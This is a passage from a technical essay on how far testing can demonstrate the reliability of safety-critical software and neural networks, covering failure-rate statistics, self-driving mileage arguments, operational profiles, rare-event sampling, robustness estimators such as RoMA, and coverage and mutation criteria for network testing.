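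Butler and Finelli saw two options, both unappealing. Engineers could relax the requirement until they could test it, or stop trying to demonstrate it by experiment.

### Is there a fixed limit?

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year, but they emphasized evidence. They examined the possible sources (testing, reliability growth models, redundancy and good development practice) and found that none could support a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. Combining them helped only a little. Better mathematics would not help much either, because the problem was a lack of evidence. Even if engineers built a system that reliable, they would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

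The committee behind the aviation standard DO-178B had faced the same difficulty. It considered setting numerical requirements for software errors but decided that the available methods could not give results with enough confidence, so the standard prescribes a process instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that such a process provides far less assurance than is needed.

They preferred to design the surrounding system so that it relies less heavily on the software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not allow safety-critical software to be assigned a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴, however carefully it had been developed. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The same principle applies to the runway camera, because the pilots still watch the runway themselves.

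Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had never proposed the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for which later writers often cited their 1993 paper, and that applying the same limit to every system would be absurd. What testing can support depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required. A protection program of a few lines, which acts once a year, is much easier to test than air traffic control software. They also disagreed with engineers who took their work as a reason to give up probabilities for software altogether, and with others who took it to show that DO-178B was right not to ask for one in a billion, since nobody could demonstrate it. In their view, a calculation is useful if it shows how little confidence we can have in a system before it enters service.

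Ashmore (2014), who worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require quantification, and developers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

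Reliability requirements have become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁹, compared with 10⁻⁷ for the one at Sizewell B. These figures apply to the whole protection system, not just its software.

### How far would a self-driving car have to drive?

Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no more deadly, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

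That is the most favourable case, because some deaths are likely even if the cars are as safe as human drivers. Measuring a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could demonstrate a low death rate by test-driving the cars before putting them on sale. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would support a similar claim about the injury rate.

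When they wrote, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reports, the fleet would have passed 275 million miles in July.

This distance alone doesn't prove the claim. The miles must be free of deaths, whoever caused the crash, because the human rate includes every death. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. The human rate also covers all vehicles on all American roads, including motorcycles, while Waymo operates in selected cities. Waymo's software also changed over these miles. Because the company accumulated them in service, they don't contradict the conclusion that Kalra and Paddock drew about testing before release.

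For less extreme outcomes, Waymo's fleet has already produced enough data for a useful comparison. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports the company's figures up to March 2026. They show 45 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had on the same roads, a reduction of 94%. This implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 48. The 95% upper limit for a count of 3 is 7.75, so the reduction is at least 84% if the 48 is right. The 48 is Waymo's own estimate, and an error in it would matter more than the statistical uncertainty.

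### Getting more from each test

The simplest way to shorten a test is to run many copies at once. This suits neural networks in one respect, because every copy has the same weights and behaves the same way. But the copies still need independent demands. If 100 cars drive through the same city on the same foggy morning, they may all meet the same problem, and the engineers will have learned less than the combined mileage suggests.

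Butler and Finelli also showed that testing faster than real time could make even extreme targets feasible for a system that acts rarely. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their one-in-a-billion mission falls from 1.14 million years to 16 months. Flight controls don't benefit because they handle at least ten inputs every second. Butler and Finelli warned that checking whether an output is correct can take longer than producing it.

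The runway network acts once per approach, so it is the kind of system that benefits. At a tenth of a second per image, it could process three billion images in nine and a half years on one computer, or in less than four days on a thousand. But the team would need images with trusted labels from three billion independent approaches, and its fleet would take 13,700 years to fly them.

A simulator can generate the approaches and label them automatically, because it places the objects on the runway itself. The test then measures how often the network fails in the simulator. To apply the result to real flights, the team has to assume that the simulated images are realistic enough for the network to respond as it would in service, and that rare situations occur about as often as they do there. It also has to trust the program that runs the tests and marks the answers. Littlewood and Strigini observed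 in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests possible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle, which judges whether each answer is correct, had become the main limit on what the results could support.

Their 1993 paper offers a cautious way to allow for such doubts, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever an assumption is false:

chance of failure ≤ chance that the simulator is misleading + chance of failure if it is not

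Suppose simulated tests support a failure rate of one in a million, but the team thinks there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out something important. Adding the two gives a worst-case failure rate of about 1%, and running ten times as many simulated approaches would hardly change it. This is a worst case because it assumes that the network would fail on every approach if the simulator were flawed. Still, after a certain point the team would do better to compare the simulator with real flights than to run it for longer.

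Rare-event sampling reduces the number of simulated tests by concentrating on inputs that come close to causing a failure. Webb and colleagues applied one such technique, multilevel splitting, to neural networks in 2019. It relies on the network's numerical scores, which show how near an output is to being wrong. In the runway case, it could work like this:

1. Generate 1,000 random inputs and keep the 100 on which the network came closest to a wrong report.
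2. Make small random changes to those 100 to produce 1,000 new inputs, discarding any that are further from failure than the worst of the 100.
3. Keep the 100 closest to failure again, and repeat until a good share of the inputs cause wrong reports.

Each round of selection keeps a tenth of the inputs, so it reaches a region about ten times rarer than the last. If the team makes eight selections and finds that 30% of the next 1,000 inputs cause wrong reports, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or three in a billion. The procedure uses 9,000 inputs, plus the intermediate steps needed to produce them. With ordinary random sampling, the team would expect to run more than 300 million inputs before seeing a failure.

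This method depends on inputs similar to a failure bringing the network close to an error. If the network is confidently wrong about one unusual kind of obstacle but handles all similar inputs easily, the search may never find that failure, and the estimate will then be too low. The small changes must also reach the whole region, not only the area around a few early survivors. Unlike the Clopper-Pearson limit, the estimate has no exact guarantee for a test of limited size.

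The method also needs a probability distribution from which a computer can draw inputs. Webb and colleagues used random changes to individual images, for which the distribution is easy to write down. They therefore estimated how often a network misclassifies near copies of a known image. To estimate a pfd in the same way, the runway team would need a model that generates whole approaches, with each kind of weather, light and obstacle as common as it is in service.

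## What do test results show when the conditions of use differ from the tests?

A confidence limit applies to the mix of demands that the team sampled. If the team tested the runway network mostly in clear weather and the airline then flies to rainy airports, neither the failure count nor the limit describes the airline's flights. The team has to know the airline's operational profile to correct them.

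### Why the profile is hard to know

John Musa described the operational profile in 1993 as a way to quantify how people would use software. For a ticket machine with 20 functions, engineers can count how often customers choose each function and test the functions in the same proportions.

No such list exists for images. A small image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 pixels, and even if each could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images, too many to estimate the probability of each by counting. Text has the same problem, and what people type also changes as they learn what a system can do.

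Engineers describe the operational profile by conditions they can count, such as light, weather and obstacles. They have to choose conditions that affect the network and find out how common each one is in use. The training data are a poor guide to this because, as *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* points out, developers usually collect balanced data so that a network learns every category, often before they know how people will use it.

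### Reweighting the runway test

Suppose the team tests the runway network on 4,000 approaches. It fails once on 3,000 clear-day approaches and four times on 1,000 rainy ones, so its overall failure rate is 0.125%. The team then learns that 60% of the airline's approaches are rainy. It can weight each failure rate by the share of real approaches in that weather:

estimated pfd = 0.4 × 1/3,000 + 0.6 × 4/1,000 = 0.00253

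The estimate is now 0.253%, about twice the original figure, even though the network and test results are the same. It would meet the 0.1% target only if fewer than about 18% of approaches were rainy.

The confidence limit rises even more. Treating the 4,000 approaches as a single sample gives a 95% upper limit of 0.26%. After reweighting, the result depends mostly on the 1,000 rainy approaches. A cautious calculation allows a 2.5% chance of error for each kind of weather. This gives upper limits of 0.19% for clear days and 1.02% for rain, which combine to a weighted limit of 0.69%.

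| Test | Estimated pfd | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 approaches, a quarter of them rainy | 0.125% | 0.26% |
| The same results, reweighted to 60% rain | 0.253% | 0.69% |
| 4,000 new approaches, drawn at random from the airline's flights, with ten failures | 0.250% | 0.42% |

The cautious method somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the two rates are unlikely to both be at their upper limits. But the reweighted estimate has still lost some precision. Its variance suggests it is only about as precise as an estimate from 1,740 approaches drawn at random from the airline's flights.

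Reweighting can't account for a condition the team never tested. If 2% of approaches are in snow and the test included none, the overall failure rate could be from about 0.25% to 2.25%, depending on how often the network fails in snow. Reweighting also assumes that the failure rate within each category stays the same. If the test approaches had light drizzle and the airline flies through downpours, the rain failure rate of 4 in 1,000 is wrong, and using the correct share of rainy flights doesn't fix it.

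Even when the average failure rate is correct, a system can work badly for one group. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that is allowed to miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, so the system roughly meets its requirement while missing one group 200 times as often as the other. Wiesbrock concludes that the limit has to apply to each group separately, which means the team needs enough tests for each.

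### What happened when researchers collected new test images

Accuracy can fall because of unintended differences as well as known ones such as rain. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing classifiers on them. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10.

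One suspect was the reuse of test sets. Researchers had compared their models on the same images for years, and anyone who keeps the version with the best score is partly selecting for luck. Suppose the runway team trains 20 networks, each with a pfd of exactly 0.001, and runs them all on the same 2,995 approaches. Each has a 5% chance of making no mistakes. If their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one had a perfect score, and the team could submit that one. (In practice, similar networks tend to fail on the same images, so the chance would be lower.)

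The models' ranking hardly changed between the old images and the new ones, and each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with more than a point on the new. If reuse of the old images had caused the fall in accuracy, the models that scored best on them should have lost much of their lead on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the classifiers could not generalize to even this small change.

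Later work supported Recht and colleagues on test-set reuse but explained much of the fall in accuracy they had found. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 machine learning competitions and found little evidence that reusing test sets had substantially inflated the results. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the new ImageNet images to the old ones. The team had matched images by the share of people who agreed that the label fitted, but estimated that share from a limited number of people, so some hard images looked easier than they were. After correcting for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point fall in accuracy remained unexplained.

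This is reassuring for researchers who want to know which of two models is better, but much less so for the runway team, because an unexplained change of 3.6 points is 36 times the team's permitted failure rate.

### Modelling the conditions of use

In September 2026, Wiesbrock proposed a more systematic way to describe the operational profile, with automatic trains as his example. The modeller lists everything that matters in the operational design domain and divides each item into classes, such as urban, regional, freight and high-speed lines, or sharp and gentle curves. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case, and the model must include its probability.

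Writing down all these probabilities is impractical because every new class multiplies the number of combinations. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller only for the frequency of each class by itself and for simple rules about how the items depend on each other, such as that faster lines have gentler curves. An algorithm then finds combination probabilities that fit both the frequencies and the rules.

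The rules matter because the individual frequencies of two conditions don't determine how often they occur together. If 60% of runway approaches are rainy and 50% have poor visibility, the share with both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. It is 30% if rain and visibility are unrelated, and 50% if visibility is poor only when it rains. A network that fails mainly when both occur would have a very different pfd in each case.

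Once the model is complete, a computer draws abstract test cases at random and fills in the details, such as a speed of 87 kilometres an hour for a "fast" train. A simulator can then turn the description into images. Wiesbrock also gives a formula for the number of tests. Distinguishing a network with a pfd of 0.0005 from one with a pfd of 0.001, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 31,500 tests.

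A team can use the same model to reweight old tests by assigning each test to a class and comparing how often that class occurs in the test set with its modelled probability. The tests need labels detailed enough to assign each one to a class, and every class with an appreciable probability needs at least some tests. Ideally, the modeller would keep dividing the classes until the network was equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model is better than none.

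His team has run an exploratory trial of the approach in a railway research project but has yet to test it in depth on a particular AI system. The railway demonstration assigns equal probabilities to several items and leaves out details such as drivers slowing down near a crossing. Calculations based on such a model can be correct and still give a failure rate that doesn't apply to the real railway. But because the model is written down, a railway company can check the assumptions against its own records.

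### Getting more from each label

An airline can record real approaches and draw test images from them at random instead of modelling its profile. The recordings are cheap, but people have to label the images, and if the network rarely fails, nearly all of their labels just confirm correct answers.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo describe a way to reduce the waste in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021). They sample from operational data but favour inputs that show signs of causing an error, and then correct the estimate for having favoured them. If N is the number of recorded images, a standard formula for such a correction is:

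estimated pfd = (1/N) × Σ (1 / chance of selecting the image)

The sum covers only the selected images on which the network failed. An image that the team was unlikely to select gets more weight, because it represents more unlabelled images.

For example, suppose the airline has 100,000 recorded images and the network is wrong on 200 of them, though nobody knows this yet. The network reports low confidence on 10,000 images, which include 180 of the errors. The other 20 errors are among the 90,000 images on which it reports high confidence. The team can label only 2,000 images.

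If the team labels 2,000 images chosen at random, it should find about four errors, and its estimate of the error rate will typically be off by about 0.10 percentage points. If it instead labels 1,000 images from each group, it should find about 18 errors, which gives it more failures to study, and the typical deviation falls to 0.06 points. Random selection would require about 5,600 labeled images to be that precise.

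If the network's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the estimate remains unbiased but is less precise than one from random selection, with a typical deviation of 0.13 points. Confident errors also reduce precision, because each one in the labelled sample represents 90 images and adds 0.09 points to the estimate, almost the entire failure rate allowed for the runway network.

*DeepSample* (2024) introduces five more sampling techniques and compares them with three existing ones, for networks that choose a category and networks that output a number. All the techniques depend on the recordings, so if the airline made the recordings in summer, careful sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate only for summer.

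Replacing the people who label the images would save even more work, but it introduces large errors. In *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* (2020), Guerriero tried two automatic replacements, called oracles, on a network that read handwritten digits correctly about 96% of the time. The first, a set of rules partly learned from the training data, estimated the network's reliability at about 92%, which implies roughly double the true failure rate of 4%. The second, a majority vote among three networks, estimated it at 98.5%, which implies less than half the true failure rate, because a wrong answer counts as correct when most of the networks make the same mistake. Guerriero prefers the rules because they underestimate reliability rather than overestimate it.

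### Dividing the inputs into cells

A single label can also serve for many tests, if small changes to an image leave the right answer unchanged. Zhao, Huang and colleagues build on this idea in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*. They divide all possible inputs into small cells and calculate:

pfd = Σ (chance that an input falls in the cell) × (failure rate within the cell)

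Their main example is a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a network has to sort points in a square into two classes. The method has four steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between two points with different labels, which was 0.004013, and cut the square into 62,500 cells with sides of 0.004. Each cell should then have only one right answer.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell by placing a smooth bump on every collected point and adding up the bumps.
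3. Draw random points within each cell and count how many the network gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell and add up the results.

The researchers take the right answer for a cell from the labelled points inside it. If those points have different labels, they assume the network always fails there. If a cell has no labelled points, they accept whichever answer the network gives most often.

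| Data set | Error rate on test data | Average failure rate of the cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the Siemens example, the weighted figure is higher than the plain average because the network tends to fail near the border between the classes, where inputs are also most common.

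The weighted figures for the artificial points are hard to trust, though. Zhao and colleagues assume that the collected points are random draws from the profile. If so, the ordinary test error estimates the same pfd, but for the sparse points it is almost ten times the weighted figure. They take the low cell averages as a sign that the network is robust. The rule for empty cells probably also lowers these averages, because when a network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong answer wins the vote and it counts as perfect there.

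There is also a problem with the confidence limits. For the Siemens example, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002. The paper's formula then gives a 97.5% upper limit of about 0.9%, but the printed limit is 0.49%, which is the result of using the variance in place of the standard deviation. Unless the column headed "variance" contains standard deviations, the correct limit is almost twice the printed one.

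Images make the method much harder to apply, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Zhao and colleagues used a second network to compress each digit to 8 numbers and each photograph to 16, then divided this smaller space into cells. Even then, they could examine only the most frequently used cells, 170,000 for the digits and 23,000 for the photographs. At 6.74 seconds per cell, the photographs needed about 43 hours of computing. The image results have no confidence limits.

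Zhao and colleagues suggest assuming that the network always fails in the cells left unexamined. If the examined cells cover 99% of use, this assumption adds one percentage point to the pfd. The runway team would have to examine cells covering more than 99.9% of use before it could use this method to show that its network meets the target.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the method to give confidence limits for images. They take a random sample of the collected images, estimate the failure rate close to each, and weight the results by how common such images are. Their limits account for sampling variation, but they treat errors in the estimated profile and in the individual failure rates as negligible. They also assume that changes within a cell are uniformly random, although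 real changes in light or weather follow patterns.

Dong and colleagues ran tests on a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects and a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training the underwater vehicle's network on deliberately misleading images lowered its estimated failure rate. For the robot, the same kind of training reduced the average precision of its detections from 0.98 to about 0.81, a loss that measuring robustness alone would not have revealed. They warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

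### RoMA

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, concentrate on a single part of this problem. They estimate the chance that random noise will make a network misclassify an image that it normally gets right. RoMA works on one image at a time and doesn't need access to the network's weights:

1. Make about 1,000 copies of the image and add random noise to each, up to a set limit per pixel.
2. Run the copies through the network and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
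3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation and test again. If the scores still don't fit, stop without a result.
4. Use the curve to calculate the chance that a wrong label will score above a chosen threshold, such as 60%.

In one example with 10,000 noisy copies of an image, the wrong-label scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 4% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. RoMA's robustness score for the image is therefore about 96%.

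RoMA does not count errors made with confidence below the threshold. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is low. If the runway camera has no such warning, a wrong "clear" at 55% confidence is a failure that RoMA leaves out.

Levy and Katz ran the method on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The average chance of a confident error was 0.6% for trucks and 2.9% for cats, a difference that a single figure for the whole network would have hidden.

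### Do the scores follow a bell curve?

Before any transformation, only 1,282 of the 10,000 images had scores that followed a normal distribution. The Box-Cox transformation replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, where a program chooses λ to bring the scores as close to a normal distribution as possible. With this transformation, RoMA produced a result for about 90% of the images in the comparison of categories, and for 82% of the runs in an experiment with different amounts of noise. The network may not be equally robust on the images without a result.

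Levy and Katz argue that the test for normality makes the scores valid, because RoMA stops if the data don't fit a normal curve. But a sample of 1,000 can only show that the curve fits where most of the scores are. The probability of a rare error depends on the far end of the curve, where there may be no scores at all.

If the threshold is five standard deviations above the mean, the bell curve gives a chance of error of about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that one noise pattern in 10,000 makes the network confidently wrong, while the rest produce a perfect bell curve. The true chance of error is then about 350 times the estimate, and a sample of 1,000 patterns has a 90% chance of including none of the harmful ones. Even if the curve is right, underestimating the standard deviation by 5% makes the estimate less than a third of the true chance.

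RoMA also measures the effect of noise, not the failure rate in use. Levy and Katz mention scratches on a lens as a natural source of noise, but their experiments change pixels at random, whereas a scratch or a raindrop changes a group of neighbouring pixels in the same way. The method can use other kinds of noise if somebody supplies a realistic distribution, but that again requires knowing the operational profile.

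### gRoMA

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended the method from single images to whole categories by averaging the scores of 100 images from each category. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The aeroplane images all showed one type of airliner, and the researchers expected this similarity to produce a high score.

The gRoMA score averages over only the images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so the 6.3% of ordinary test images that this network got wrong do not affect the score.

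Levy and colleagues set a tolerance of five percentage points and calculated that the chance of a larger error was below 0.16% for every category. Five points is 50 times the runway network's permitted failure rate. The calculation is also optimistic, because they set the range of scores in Hoeffding's inequality to five standard deviations either side of the mean, although a robustness score can be anything from 0 to 1. With that full range and 100 images, the inequality allows up to a 61% chance that the average is at least five points too high.

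### Is an error of 1% small enough?

Levy and Perl, who base a proposed legal certificate on RoMA, report a comparison between RoMA and an exact method that calculates the true error probability by dividing up the input space. The comparison used the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, for which exact calculation is sometimes feasible. RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1% and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Levy and Perl conclude that RoMA is accurate enough for critical systems.

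The accuracy of the estimates depends on what "less than 1%" means, which is not specified. If it means one percentage point, a network that fails 0.9% of the time could receive an estimate of zero, although its failure rate is nine times the runway limit. An estimate that could be off by one point would be useless for the flight-control target of one failure in a billion hours. If it means one hundredth of the true value, the accuracy is excellent, but the comparison supports it only for networks and error rates like those tested. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while networks that process images have thousands. A more convincing comparison would use cases in which the exact rate is 0.1% or lower and report the ratio of the estimate to the exact rate.

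The team doesn't need the bell curve to check the runway network against its target. Noisy copies need no new labels, so the team can run 2,995 copies of an image and count the errors. If there are none, the chance of an error from that kind of noise on that image is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution of the scores. This takes only three times as many copies as RoMA normally uses. The bell curve saves a lot of work only when the errors are much rarer. To show a rate below one in a million by counting, the team would need about three million copies of each image, but a sample of 1,000 can't show whether the curve still fits at that rate.

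## How does one know that a network has been tested enough?

The runway team can calculate how many tests it needs to check its network against a target failure rate. For a target of one in 1,000, it needs 2,995 random approaches without a failure. But engineers also test a network to find faults they can repair, and they have no such formula for deciding when to stop looking. Tests that suit one aim can be misleading for the other.

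Suppose 2% of approaches happen in rain at dusk. The network is wrong on one in 100 of those and on one in 5,000 of the others, so its pfd is 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.0002, or about 0.0004, which is within the permitted limit. The team has time for 1,000 tests. If it draws them at random, it has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures. If it runs all 1,000 in rain at dusk, it should find about ten failures, which the engineers can study. But ten failures in 1,000 tests is a rate of 1%, 25 times the pfd and ten times the limit.

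Choosing tests for variety can instead make the estimate too low. Suppose the team tests one image from each of the 480 boxes into which it divided the operating conditions, and the network fails in only one box. The measured failure rate is about 0.2%. But if 5% of the airline's approaches belong in that box and the network always fails there, the pfd is 5%.

A team can correct for favouring some recorded images if it knows the probability of selecting each one. Many fault-finding methods do not provide these probabilities, because they alter an image step by step until the network gets it wrong.

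Researchers have proposed measures of test adequacy to judge whether a search for faults was thorough. A test set is adequate to the degree that engineers can trust its results. Most of these measures are coverage criteria, which are based on how much of a program, network or input space the tests have exercised.

### Code coverage

The statement coverage that DO-178C requires reveals little about a network, since any input runs all of the code. Branch coverage is no more informative. The program's main branch is the ReLU, which replaces a sum with zero if it is negative. Almost any image makes some sums negative and others positive, so the first test also covers both outcomes.

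*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage in 15 networks that recognise digits and photographs, steer cars or detect malicious software. Ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of code in all 15.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons, the units of the network, instead of lines of code. For a chosen threshold t:

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test) / (number of neurons)

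At a threshold of 0.75, the same ten inputs covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, depending on the network.

A small example from Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, shows how the count works. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two layers of three neurons:

A1 = 4x₁ + x₂, A2 = −2x₂, A3 = −x₁ + x₂

B1 = 2A1 − 7A2 + A3, B2 = 3A1 + 6A2 − 5A3, B3 = −A1 + 4A2 + 9A3

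Each neuron passes on a negative sum as zero. The table gives the sums before that step.

| Input | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |

With a threshold of zero, the input (0, −1) activates A2, B2 and B3, so coverage is 50%. Adding (0, 1) activates the other three and raises coverage to 100%. Six neurons can be on or off in up to 64 combinations (though the weights rule some out), and these two tests have produced two. With a threshold of 2.5, the same tests cover only 50%, because no neuron in the first layer reaches that value.

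Ma and colleagues objected to this threshold in *DeepGauge* (2018), since different neurons have very different ranges of output. They first record the range that each neuron produces on the training data, and then define finer measures:

- K-multisection coverage cuts each neuron's range into k sections and reports the share of sections that the tests reach.
- Boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons beyond either end of their ranges, with each end of each neuron counting once.
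- Strong activation coverage is the share of neurons that the tests push above the top of their ranges.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

Suppose B2 produced outputs from 0 to 10 in training, and k is 10. The three inputs in the table give it outputs of 12, 0 and 1.2. They reach two of its ten sections, and the 12 counts towards both boundary and strong activation coverage.

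Sun and colleagues thought neuron coverage was too easy to satisfy. They adapted modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests of Level A software to show that each condition affects a decision on its own. Their sign-sign criterion applies to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover the pair (A1, B1) if A1 and B1 both change sign from one test to the other and no other neuron in A1's layer does.

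Only A1 changes sign in the first layer between (0.1, 0) and (0, −1), if we count zero as positive, as Sun and colleagues do. B1 and B3 change sign in the second layer, so the two tests cover the pairs (A1, B1) and (A1, B3). No other two inputs in the table differ in the sign of only one first-layer neuron, so the three tests cover just two of the nine pairs, although the tests activate every neuron.

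The other three criteria in the family allow for changes in value. For example, when the input changes from (0, 1) to (0.1, 0.1), no first-layer neuron changes sign, but B3 goes from 8 to −0.5. Under the value-sign criterion, B3's sign change is attributed to the first-layer neurons whose values changed enough, as defined by the developer.

### Comparing tests with the training data

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test is for the network. The outputs of a chosen layer form a list of numbers for each image, called its activation trace. The distance-based version compares traces:

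surprise = a / b

Here a is the distance from the test image's trace to the nearest training trace in the class the network assigned to the image. The distance from that training trace to the nearest one in any other class is b. If a is 0.3 and b is 1.5, the surprise is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. A likelihood-based version estimates how densely the training traces cluster around the test image's trace, and gives a higher surprise where they are sparse.

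To calculate coverage from surprise, the team divides the range of surprise, say from 0 to 2, into ten equal bins and finds the share of bins that contain a test. Three tests with surprises of 0.1, 0.15 and 1.3 fall into two of the ten bins, so coverage is 20%.

Input distribution coverage uses a separate network, a variational autoencoder, to compress each image into a few numbers that describe its main features. It does not use the tested network. The method divides each number's range into intervals and counts the combinations of intervals that the tests include. With eight numbers and five intervals each, there are 28 pairs of numbers and 25 combinations per pair, or 700 combinations to cover. This resembles checking every pair of operating conditions, except that nobody has to list the conditions. However, a missing combination may not correspond to anything a person could photograph.

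### Mutation scores

Mutation testing checks whether the tests detect deliberate damage to the network. Engineers make many altered copies, called mutants, for instance by changing some weights. A test input kills a mutant if the original network classifies it correctly and the mutant does not.

*TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) shows that the mutation score depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it. In its example, the original network correctly reads four images of handwritten digits (3, 5, 3 and 7). One mutant misreads the first two images and another misreads all four.

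| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mutants that at least one test kills | 2 / 2 | 100% |
| Share of mutant-and-digit combinations that the tests kill | (2 + 3) / (2 × 10) | 25% |
| Share of mutants that change the answer, averaged over the tests | (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 | 75% |

Engineers can also plant the fault before training, by corrupting the data or the training program. This imitates real mistakes better, but each mutant has to be trained separately. For one small digit-recognition network, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues needed under 49 minutes to analyse mutants made by altering the trained network, and over 123 hours for mutants with faults planted before training.

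*ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a single program that computes many of these measures. The paper cites interviews in which industrial practitioners called the existing tools difficult to use, partly because each needs its own setup and some have no public code. The program makes the scores easier to compute, but the paper doesn't test whether they predict faults.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

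Pei and colleagues built a search method around neuron coverage. It takes several networks trained for the same task and an image on which they agree, and changes the image a little at a time to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. The networks serve as pseudo-oracles for one another, so nobody has to label the image. In one case, a driving network steered left correctly, but turned right into a guardrail when the method darkened the picture. The search found 1,720 disagreements for that type of network from 2,000 starting images. (The network does not fail on 86% of roads, of course, since the search was looking for trouble.)

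They also ran the search on digits with and without the coverage goal. Each pair of runs used 2,000 starting images.

| Run | Disagreements without the goal | Disagreements with the goal | Neuron coverage without | Neuron coverage with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 871 | 776 | 69.4% | 70.6% |
| 2 | 789 | 680 | 66.7% | 67.8% |
| 3 | 734 | 658 | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Pursuing coverage reduced the number of disagreements by about 12%. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the images they found were more diverse, and many disagreements may have the same cause. But they measured diversity by how much the pixels had changed from the starting image, which doesn't show how many different causes they had found.

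Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that rewards activating more neurons to existing algorithms that alter an image until a network misclassifies it. Test sets with higher neuron coverage tended to expose fewer failures, contain less natural images, and spread the network's answers less evenly over the categories. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* (2023) describes this work as refuting neuron coverage, which is only one measure of diversity.

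The experiment is strong evidence against using neuron coverage to guide a search. It is weaker evidence about test sets that people collect in the ordinary way, because an algorithm with two goals will usually do worse on each than an algorithm that pursues only that goal.

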